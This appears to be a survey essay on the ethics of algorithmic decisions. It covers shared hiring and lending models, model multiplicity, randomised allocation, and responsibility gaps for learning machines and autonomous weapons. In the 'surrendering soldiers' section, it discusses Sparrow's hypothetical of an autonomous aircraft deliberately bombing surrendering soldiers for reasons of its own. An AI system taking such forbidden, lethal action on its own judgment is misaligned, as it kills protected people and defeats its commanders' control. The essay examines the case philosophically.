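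Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement concerns the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a later chapter. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may therefore have to answer the objection that the system does not yet legally count as high-risk.

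## Arguments and formal models about one system making many decisions

A system that assesses more people makes more mistakes, but separate systems with the same error rate would make as many in total. Sharing a system mainly changes who is affected by them. Suppose three lenders assess the same 1,000 creditworthy applicants and each wrongly refuses 100, making 300 wrongful refusals in total. If the lenders share one model, they all refuse the same 100 people, who get no loan. If their errors are independent, about 270 people are refused at least once, but on average only one is refused by all three lenders (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000).

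Critics hold that concentrating errors on the same people is a wrong in itself, in addition to the individual errors. Their opponents reply that examples with no limit on the number of loans are misleading, because employers have a limited number of jobs to fill.

### When an arbitrary decision becomes a wrong

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman 2022) begins with a single arbitrary decision, such as a manager's choice to interview only people with purple shoelaces. The manager is following a rule, so the complaint cannot be that the manager has no rule. Creel and Hellman conclude that the most plausible complaint is that the rule does not serve the manager's own aims, judged over many cases and on the evidence available. A good test that misjudges one applicant is not arbitrary in this sense.

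The complaint then holds only if employers owe it to applicants to pursue the employers' own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe that they do. They allow that an employer who announces criteria may owe something to people who relied on them, and that courts have a duty to be accurate. Rejecting someone because of race is wrong even when race predicts something the employer cares about, so a rational decision can still wrong the applicant.

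Creel and Hellman reach a different verdict when many employers use the same model. A model can learn accidental patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting. If the few Williams College graduates in the data happened to be bad employees, the model may reject everyone who went there. A Williams graduate can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but she is shut out of the whole industry if every employer uses it. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from an important area of life does enough harm to need a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, while a rule that works well at least serves the employer's interest, though that may not be enough when the exclusion is very broad.

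This can happen even when employers buy different products, because models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. Many image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a database of 14 million labelled pictures. Creel and Hellman write that these classifiers rely so heavily on background texture that they with high confidence labelled a dragonfly on a cross-hatched lawn chair a manhole cover.

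These papers mostly assume that broad exclusion is wrong, and cite theories of freedom and equality that would support this. But exclusion alone can't be enough to make the treatment wrong. If every accounting firm rejects a person who cannot add, that person has no obvious complaint. A rejected person's complaint is much stronger if the firms could have treated them differently with little or no loss.

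### Equally accurate models that disagree

Firms can often choose among many models that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. In Creel and Hellman's example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model selects all ten except Juan, and another selects all ten except Alice. Each model is right about 999 people, so the employer has no reason based on accuracy to prefer either, but the choice determines whether Juan or Alice is shortlisted.

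Such disagreements arise because the training data do not settle every case. Suppose in the county's old court records, people who had missed court dates usually had another charge pending. A model could give most of the weight to either fact and predict the old cases about equally well. Two models that weighted different facts would make different predictions for a new defendant who has a pending charge but has never missed court. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes, including noise in the data and the random numbers with which training starts. All the models that perform nearly as well as the best one form what researchers call the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

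*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarises research finding that disagreement between similarly accurate models is greatest near the decision threshold and disproportionately affects people from minority groups. Such disagreement may be less common than theory allows. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. They used records of 17,542 releases to build simple scoring models of similar accuracy, and found that the models agreed about individuals substantially more often than they would in the mathematical worst case.

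For the remaining disagreements, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, so that no prisoner can complain that an equally good model would have assigned them a lower risk. However, this rule misses at least as many future reoffenders as any single model in the set, and an external audit had already found that RisCanvi missed many. Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, suggests that organisations using a model should be told when equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about a person, so that they can judge whether to rely on the output.

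Jain, Wang and colleagues deny that using one model from the set is arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, because every model in it serves the employer's purposes. They are right about each model alone, but the employer has no reason to choose the model that rejects Juan over the one that rejects Alice, and could use both without losing accuracy.

### How a better ranking can produce worse hires

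The argument so far concerns harm to applicants, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used a model to show that sharing an algorithm can also harm the firms, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each firm used before.

1. Two firms want one employee each. Every candidate has a true value, which neither firm can see.
2. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators err independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking.
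3. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate on its own.

An invented example shows how two firms can hire worse by sharing a more accurate algorithm. Each firm hires one of three candidates. Ana would earn a firm €20,000 a year, Ben €10,000 and Cleo nothing. A human evaluator usually ranks them in that order, but 20 percent of the time overlooks Ana and puts her last. The algorithm makes this mistake only 6 percent of the time. If the firms use separate evaluators who err independently, they hire Ana and Ben unless both evaluators overlook Ana, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they share the algorithm, they lose Ana whenever it errs, which is 6 percent of the time.

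Neither firm has an incentive to go back to its evaluator. The table gives a firm's average profit if it is equally likely to hire first or second.

| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | €14,600 | €14,180 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | €15,580 | €14,400 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then earns €14,400, but would have earned €14,600 if both had used their evaluators.

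Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on each list is still better on average than the second choice. The firm that hires second then gains from having a list of its own.
- The firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a worse judge leaves better candidates behind.

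The proof starts with an algorithm only as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm then prefers its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually does equally well with either choice. By the second condition, it still does worse than it would if both firms used evaluators. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, both firms adopt it, even though both would do better if they both used evaluators.

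The harm arises only when the algorithm is moderately more accurate than the separate evaluators. In the example, a shared algorithm that overlooked Ana less than 4 percent of the time would improve on separate evaluators. If it overlooked her more than about 7.7 percent of the time, the second firm would keep its evaluator. Whether the conditions for harm hold also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They hold for three candidates if the errors in the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model, sharing an algorithm has no effect.

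The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. One is about 4 percent, and in an example with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The result shows that accuracy for one firm does not guarantee good results for the firms as a group, but gives little reason to expect large losses in practice.

Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) found a larger effect with many firms. In their model, each firm makes offers to everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. If the firms' scores are independent, an applicant needs to exceed only one cutoff to get a job. As the number of firms grows, the best applicants almost always get a job and the rest almost never do, even if each firm judges badly. This holds only if very large errors are rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when such errors are common,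 separate scores become no better than a random draw.

Applicants can nevertheless benefit from a shared ranking. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone with a high enough score gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite. Sending many applications also gives less of an advantage, because every application gets the same score. This matters in American college admissions, where applicants who sent 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

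### Rejection when the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared ranking need not leave more people without work. If the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. When 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking.

They illustrate this with candidates A, B and C and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders. C is jobless in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs. C is jobless if the first firm picks somebody else and the second firm prefers the other remaining candidate:

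- The first firm ranks A top in two of its six orders, and the second ranks B above C in three of its six, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- The first firm ranks B top in two orders, and the second ranks A above C in three, which makes another 6.

So C is jobless in 12 of 36 cases. If every ranking is equally likely, C's risk is one third under either system.

Real rankings contain some information about the candidates, so the two systems usually exclude different people. In the earlier example, one of the three candidates is always jobless, but Ana is the jobless one 6 percent of the time with the shared algorithm and 4 percent with separate evaluators. Peng and Garg likewise find that a shared ranking is more likely to exclude applicants whom fully informed firms would have hired. The reply therefore refutes the claim that sharing leaves more people jobless, but it doesn't answer the complaint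 that sharing excludes the wrong people.

Critics also worry that a shared algorithm could exclude a whole racial or other social group. Hedden and Raghavan show that this depends on how the algorithms rank people. If every available algorithm ranked all the members of some group last, a shared one would certainly exclude a group, while separate ones might not. But separate algorithms can exclude a group that none of them ranks last, since a candidate whom every firm ranks second can lose to a different person each time. They do not think either assumption is obviously more realistic, and settling the question seems to require data more than further models. Researchers have begun to measure repeated rejection by shared software, as in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026).

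### Lost information and unfamiliar candidates

Hedden and Raghavan concede that separate systems have an advantage in information, since twenty firms that assess candidates independently know more between them than one algorithm of similar quality. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate rankings produced better hires than a shared one. They add that the advantage shrinks when supposedly independent judges make the same mistakes, as when hiring managers everywhere overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents.

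Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration, or trying uncertain options to learn how good they are, most compelling. Suppose the first few people an algorithm recommends from an unfamiliar college happen to do badly. An algorithm that always picks whoever looks best will stop recommending that college's graduates, so it will never get the evidence that would correct its mistake. If several algorithms learn separately, some will probably have better luck with the college and keep recommending its graduates. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a group with shared information is more likely to misidentify the better of two options than several groups that learn separately.

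In that proof, everybody can choose the same option at once. Firms can't all hire the same person, so even a shared ranking forces some of them to try candidates further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates to see whether this lets a shared ranking do as well as separate ones, and found that separate rankings still did better.

Their proposed remedy is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgments of many, for instance by averaging their scores. In their simulations of a single round of hiring, the ensemble selected better candidates than either separate rankings or an ordinary shared ranking. Over repeated rounds, it also gave firms the best results and identified the best candidates about as well as separate rankings did. In the example with Ana, two firms that pooled their evaluators' rankings could hire her whenever either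 evaluator ranked her first.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical. Someone would have to keep collecting all the separate judgments, and if these came from hiring managers, the software would save little work. Singh and Castillo note that ensembles also make opacity worse, because a person can follow a single points table far more easily than an average of fifty models.

### Randomising on purpose

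Creel and Hellman propose that each employer or lender keep several models that perform about equally well and pick one at random for each decision. Juan and Alice would then each appear on about half of the shortlists. If ten employers chose independently between the two models, Juan's chance of missing every shortlist would be 1 in 1,024.

In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel bases the proposal on contractualism, Scanlon's theory that rules must be ones nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that people could reasonably reject a shared algorithm that shuts them out everywhere if a cheap and feasible alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to other people. She counts an applicant as having had a chance at a job only if a human considers the application.

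Hedden and Raghavan object to this idea of a chance, because a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They also think that reaching a shortlist often does little for someone who does not get the job, although it may give some people encouragement or interview practice. If the number of jobs stays the same, randomising shortlists only changes who goes without a job, which fails Creel's own test. Her argument works better when the benefit is the interview itself, since one person can have several interviews.

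Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, give a different justification, based on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If two patients need one kidney and their chances of survival are 51 and 49 percent, automatically giving it to the first treats the second patient's claim as if it did not exist. Broome recommends a lottery in which people with stronger claims are more likely to win. Brad Hooker objected that this could be very unfair when one claim is much stronger, because a patient with a 1 percent chance of survival could win over one with a 99 percent chance.

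Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore suggest holding a lottery only among people near the cutoff. With 100 places and 400 applicants, the top 50 would get places automatically, and the next 100 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 50. In their simulations with more than two decision-makers, giving up 2 percent of expected benefit reduced the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected by more than 20 percent. This is consistent with the fixed-jobs argument, in which each person can take only one job, so the places spread out without a lottery. In the simulations, decision-makers choose independently and the same person can win several places, so a lottery spreads the places over more people.

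Hedden and Raghavan doubt that unequal claims call for a lottery. They say that fairness may just require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim, and that Broome offers no argument against this. Even if Broome is right, they add, choosing a candidate outright can be closer to the ideal than choosing at random. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90 and 10 percent, giving the first candidate the job is closer to that than tossing a coin. This is a good objection to an even lottery but not to a correctly weighted one.

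Randomising among models also fails when they all make the same mistake. In a case study of healthcare, Jain, Wang and colleagues found that equally good models continued to exclude the same people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse when a single dataset can produce several accurate models that do not all fail the same person. Rerunning the training helps if the failure comes from random choices during training, but not if the data contain nobody like that person. If one borrower in 1,000 belongs to an unusual but creditworthy group, a shared dataset of 1,000 records has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7 percent.

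### Loans, benefits and bail

The fixed-jobs argument applies only to decisions where people compete for a limited number of places. Hedden and Raghavan think it roughly fits college admissions and lending, since colleges have a set number of places and lenders have a limited amount of money. It does not fit film awards, because every jury could honour the same actor. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

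Lending fits less well than they suggest. A bank that lends to everyone above a threshold can accept one applicant without refusing another, so Cohen and colleagues treat loans as several tries with no cap on offers. The three lenders at the start of this section would then exclude 100 creditworthy people with a shared model and about one with independent models. But extra tries also help people who will not repay. If each lender wrongly accepts 100 of every 1,000 such applicants, a shared model lets 100 of them borrow, while independent models let about 270 borrow from at least one lender. Independent models therefore act partly like a lower threshold. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, that with a fixed score threshold, separate algorithms would simply mean more jobs. Whether the extra loans are worth it depends on how the harm of being shut out of credit compares with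 the harm of default.

Welfare benefits that go to everyone who qualifies also have no fixed number of recipients. Claimants usually have only one agency to apply to, so they never had the independent tries that borrowers get by applying to several lenders. But when a program replaces a hundred caseworkers, claimants who reapply after a wrongful refusal may lose the chance of reaching a different caseworker, because the same program, with the same flaw, handles their case again.

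Releasing one defendant on bail does not prevent the release of another. Defendants can't apply to several courts, but the same person may face the same score again at a later arrest, at sentencing or in prison. Randomising would be the wrong remedy here, and Jain, Creel and Wilson exclude criminal justice from their proposal because courts must assess each defendant's claim without comparing it with anyone else's. Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk rule suits such decisions better, since it can favour one prisoner without taking a place from another.

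### Consistency and easier detection of bias

A shared system also treats identical cases identically, a benefit that critics tend to underrate. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite evidence that judges disagree with each other about the same case and with their own earlier decisions in similar ones. They do not think this inconsistency can substitute for a lottery, because social biases can concentrate its bad results on the same groups. Creel and Hellman doubt that consistency has much value of its own, since a bad rule can also treat like cases alike. Their doubt is most persuasive for private employers. Inconsistency is much more objectionable in court, where one of two defendants with the same record may go to jail because of which judge was on duty.

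Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm can also make discrimination easier to find, because the results follow directly from one ranking, whereas results under separate systems depend on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire. A shared system also handles more cases, which makes bias easier to distinguish from chance. If a firm assesses 500 men and 500 women and selects about 30 percent of them, chance alone often produces a gap of three percentage points between the sexes, which could hide a real bias of two points. With 100,000 of each, chance rarely produces a gap of even half a point. Once someone finds the flaw, fixing the shared system corrects all its later decisions, whereas two hundred employers with separate flaws would each have to find and fix their own. But all of this depends on access to the records. If the company that runs the shared system keeps them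 secret, outsiders may learn less than they would from two hundred employers, some of whom might cooperate.

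## Philosophical arguments about responsibility for delegated decisions

When a judge detains someone because of a mistaken risk score, the detainee can blame the judge, who was free to ignore the score. If software issues detention orders by itself, it is harder to say whom to blame. The programmers have never heard of the detainee, the officials who bought the software did not expect this mistake, and software cannot feel ashamed or serve a sentence. Some philosophers conclude that delegating decisions to machines can create a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Others reply that the people who chose to delegate are responsible, or that such gaps have long existed and are tolerable. Much of the debate is about weapons because errors in their use can kill people.

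### Knowledge and control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which gave the problem its name, argues that nobody is in a position to know what a learning machine will do and to control it. With ordinary machines, responsibility belongs to whoever is in that position. A manufacturer tells buyers what a machine does, and buyers accept responsibility for using it that way. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

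1. People are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. When a machine keeps learning while it works, neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control it.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.

Matthias imagines a Mars rover that, after crossing a stretch of ground, stores a picture and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It uses these records to choose later routes. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on pictures it took after landing. In another example, a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it will make some bad decisions however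 competent its makers are. Matthias does not think society can realistically give up such machines, because simpler programs could not do the same work.

The second premise depends on how much someone has to foresee. Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to avoid false alarms, the kind of error they preferred. They know that some healthy patients will get a false diagnosis, but not which ones. He says it would be unjust to blame the developers, since they did the best they could. That seems right, but their excuse is that they made a sensible choice, not that they lacked knowledge or control. If they had hidden the false alarms from clinics, they would deserve blame, even though they would be no better at predicting individual errors. Matthias admits in a footnote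 that a manufacturer who did not properly advertise a lift's dangers might be responsible for selling it. He calls this a different point, but several of his critics treat it as the main one.

Matthias's argument is also stronger for machines that keep changing after they have been tested. If a risk score stops learning before courts begin to use it, its developers can first test the finished version on thousands of cases. Matthias worries about neural networks partly because nobody can read what they have learned, but developers can still test them.

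Nearly twenty years later, The Irish Times (2023) reported that Matthias thought society could close the gap only by confronting big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is a different problem from a responsibility gap, because a company that ignores the rules is responsible for the harm but escapes the consequences. Better enforcement would solve that problem, but even perfect enforcement would not close a responsibility gap.

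### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be guilty if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has made no targeting error. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the attack will frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow rules out each candidate for the blame in turn:

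- *The programmer* is not responsible if the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, because the army then accepted the risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither wanted nor could predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- *The commander* sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.
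- *The machine* cannot be responsible unless people could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. If it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does, we would have to care about losing it as much as about losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

He adds that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Killing enemies when nobody answers for their deaths treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

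This last premise is weaker than it looks, because Sparrow makes an exception for accidents. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find someone responsible. A weapon that attacks what its commander intended 99 times and then makes one inexplicable choice does not obviously fit that description. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility*, Lauwaert (2021) rejects the premise altogether, both as a description of how armies behave and as a moral rule.

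The comparison with parents is also doubtful, because parents do not design their children to kill and cannot reprogram them when they misbehave. The claim about machines is more convincing, though it assumes that punishment has to hurt. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the underlying worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Someone who thinks punishment exists to change behaviour might count retraining as punishment, but retraining would still leave the relatives with nobody to blame.

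Most of the argument depends on the claim about the commander. Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for artillery shells that land off target, since they took that risk when they fired. He thinks the same may be true of weapons that are merely unpredictable, among which he includes the autonomous weapons of 2007. His conclusion therefore applies only to weapons that choose their targets in some stronger sense, yet are not responsible for what they choose. Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, considers this combination incoherent, because a weapon that really decides should be responsible for its decisions, and otherwise people are responsible.

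Sparrow's best reply is his example of child soldiers, who make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. But the example also suggests a way to hold commanders responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat. The prosecution did not have to show that he controlled what each child did, because the crime was recruiting and using them.

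An army could avoid the problem for a while by requiring a person to approve every attack. Sparrow expects armies to drop this requirement, because air combat may soon be too fast for a person to react, and an enemy can disrupt the communications needed for approval. Even with approval, a pilot may depend on software that labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is again unclear who is responsible.

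### Responsibility for taking a risk

Several philosophers reply that commanders are responsible for the risks they choose to take. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that being in command can give a commander enough control over a harm to be responsible for it, even without control over each step that leads to it. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that we can already deal with such machines using our everyday ideas about responsibility. Nathan Wood argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons differ too much from one another for a general verdict, and that many of them create no responsibility gap.

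Suppose an officer has to stop a truck carrying rockets. Artillery kills bystanders in 5% of such attacks, and an autonomous drone does so in 2%. She sends the drone, which hits a bus and kills bystanders. She can explain her choice, and she would deserve blame if she had ignored a safer option. If she chose well, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the deaths, but that is also true of many accidents with ordinary weapons.

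Lauwaert goes further and denies that responsibility requires control. He imagines a scientist who is handling toxic substances when a fly gets into the scientist's eye. The scientist falls, and the spilled substances make many people ill. The scientist could not control the fall, but had failed in a duty to keep the windows closed. However, the scientist did control the windows, so the example shows that control can come earlier than the harm. It does not settle whether someone can be responsible without ever having had control.

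This reply works best when people know the risk. The officer can weigh 2 percent against 5 percent, but she has no such figure if nobody has tested the drone near buses. She may deserve blame for using an untested weapon. If the tests were thorough and missed the flaw anyway, it is hard to say what she did wrong. The reply is also weaker for risks that many people create together. If five officials each approve a flaw that adds one percentage point to the weapon's error rate, the rate rises by five points, though nobody approved an increase that large.

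### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do. The person needs no causal link to the harm beyond this agreement. In return, they receive the prestige of the office.

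Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar proposal in 2022, limited to non-lethal weapons. It involves what they call a "moral gambit", in which designers, developers and users knowingly accept responsibility for the effects they cannot predict. Taddeo and Blanchard also ask for audits, a process for identifying mistakes, and interpretable systems.

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would enforce such an agreement. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack by the Islamic State, and later called it a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of the law, and the defence secretary accepted two generals' recommendation to punish nobody. Chomanski also cites an Amnesty International report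 on how American military justice handled civilian deaths in Afghanistan. Commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even though an investigation might call their own conduct into question.

This is good evidence that formally assigned responsibility may have no consequences, though one strike cannot show how often that happens. Even with better enforcement, an officer who signs a blank check can take on a duty to explain, apologise and resign, but the signature alone would not make the officer deserve blame. Similarly, an innocent person who volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence does not become guilty of the murder. The proposal may still do some good before a weapon is used, since people who must answer for a weapon have a reason to refuse one they do not understand.

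### Whether the gap is new, or bad

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no special responsibility gap, because our practices of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machines. Peter Königs asked in 2022 why responsibility gaps would be a problem at all, and found the question surprisingly hard to answer. People already live with harms for which nobody is to blame, such as earthquakes and sudden illness. Matthias himself observed that when a remotely controlled rover is lost in a sandstorm through nobody's fault, society bears the cost.

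These arguments usefully challenge the assumption that someone must be to blame for every death. But a machine, unlike an earthquake, has an owner who profits from it and decides whether to keep using it. If a company can save money by replacing accountable employees with a machine whose actions nobody is responsible for, it has an incentive to create more harm for which no one can be blamed. That incentive remains even if the problem is old and our practices for assigning responsibility are flexible.

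John Danaher argued in 2022 that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, someone dies whatever the doctor decides, and the doctor may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose could relieve the doctor of this burden, but someone still has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first. The burden then passes to whoever writes the rule, unless nobody thinks about the rule at all. Danaher's argument supports delegation only for choices with no acceptable answer, and gives no reason to welcome a gap when an autonomous weapon bombs prisoners.

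### Different kinds of missing responsibility

Much of this disagreement arises because "responsibility" means several things, and Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four possible responsibility gaps. In the case of the cancer program, a *culpability gap* arises if nobody deserves blame for a false diagnosis. A *moral accountability gap* arises if the doctors who use the program no longer understand their own decisions well enough to explain them. A *public accountability gap* arises if a public health service cannot account to citizens for what the program does. An *active responsibility gap* arises if the people around the program do not know what they are supposed to prevent, or do not care enough about preventing it.

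Legal liability is a separate matter, because a court can order a clinic to compensate a patient without finding anyone at fault, so legislators can close a gap in compensation by deciding who pays. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal provides someone who must answer for the harm, but not necessarily someone who knows how to prevent it. Königs's argument is strongest against the demand for blame and much weaker against the demand for prevention, since a hospital still needs people who look for the program's mistakes. Vredenburgh's and Lazar's theories of explanation also matter here, because an institution may owe an explanation for a decision even if nobody behaved badly.

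### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand *meaningful human control*, though governments disagree about what it requires. The American government prefers the phrase "appropriate human judgment". A paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law interprets control broadly, as the set of structures people create to manage the conduct of war. On that view, a commander can have control without watching every missile.

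Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in 2018. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions, which Matthias had also used. Their account sets two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those people have reason to spare children, its behaviour changes when children appear.
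- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

In the Kabul strike, people watched Ahmadi's car for hours, mistook containers of water for explosives, and ordered the attack. The missile hit the car they had chosen, so judged alone, it did exactly what its operators intended. But the whole operation, including the cameras, analysts and officers, failed to respond to the facts that the driver was an aid worker and that children were present. It therefore failed the tracking condition, even though people made every important decision.

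The case probably met the tracing condition, because the officers knew what a missile does and that they might have to answer for firing one. Yet the army punished nobody. Tracing identifies people whom others could fairly hold responsible, but it does not ensure that anyone does.

Suppose a drone had itself chosen the car, using a neural network. It would meet the tracking condition only if it called off the attack when children approached. It would meet the tracing condition only if somebody understood its limits, including the risk of confusing water containers with explosives. An interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles could meet both conditions without a person approving each shot. The theory thus explains why a human in the loop is neither sufficient nor always necessary for control.

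The main difficulty with the tracking condition is deciding whose reasons count. A drone could respond perfectly to a commander who wanted to kill prisoners. The word "moral" in the condition is meant to exclude this, but designers, commanders and lawyers may disagree about what morality requires, and the drone cannot follow them all if they do.

### Respect and moral reasons

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if someone were held responsible for every death. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, wrote that a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill. Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves because they violate the respect owed to an enemy's humanity.

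Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the weapon does not decide anything, because people decided when they set the rules for its targets. He also thinks the objection relies on a romantic picture of war in which soldiers face the people they kill. A gunner who fires at map coordinates may know nothing about who is there. If this does not violate the victims' dignity, Heller finds it hard to see why a more selective drone would. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that the gunner still understands what it means to kill a person, while the machine takes over part of a human role without that understanding.

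This difference is real, but whether it wrongs the person who dies is less clear. The gunner's understanding matters most if it might lead him to hold his fire. Otherwise, the victim is treated the same way in both cases. Kahn argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that those who base a ban on dignity face several major obstacles, beginning with the concept of dignity itself. A defender of the dignity objection could accept the comparison and conclude that some artillery fire is disrespectful too, but the objection would then apply to much of modern war.

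Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser also objected to autonomous weapons in 2015. They argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes go wrong. They added that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. They compared it to a soldier who feels nothing for other people and happens to kill only legitimate targets. Many people would find it troubling to send such a soldier to war.

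The objection about rules is less persuasive against systems that learn from examples, though a system trained on human decisions may copy the mistakes in them. The objection about motives also applies to people. Armies include conscripts who fight out of fear and volunteers who fight for pay, and few people think that an otherwise just army must dismiss them. A lack of moral motives may be a reason against using a weapon, but it seems too weak to outweigh saving many civilian lives.

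A more practical version concerns mercy. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues that strict obedience to the law of war could conflict with the humanitarian spirit behind it. The law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier who sees an enemy bathing in a river may choose not to shoot. A machine that attacks every lawful target would never break the law, but could kill people whom a soldier would have spared. Heller replies that compassion competes with anger and fear, which often lead soldiers to kill unlawfully. He adds that if enough soldiers refuse to kill lawful targets, their side loses, which is bad if it was defending itself. His first point implies that the value of human mercy depends on how often compassion prevails over anger and fear, but it is not a reason to build machines that attack whenever the law allows.

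### Soldiers compared with machines

Heller argues that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Critics tend to compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and stays calm, but psychologists have found that tired, frightened and overconfident people judge badly, and machines do not get tired or afraid. He also thinks that many legal rules depend on visible facts, such as a uniform or a white flag, and so require little insight into anyone's mind.

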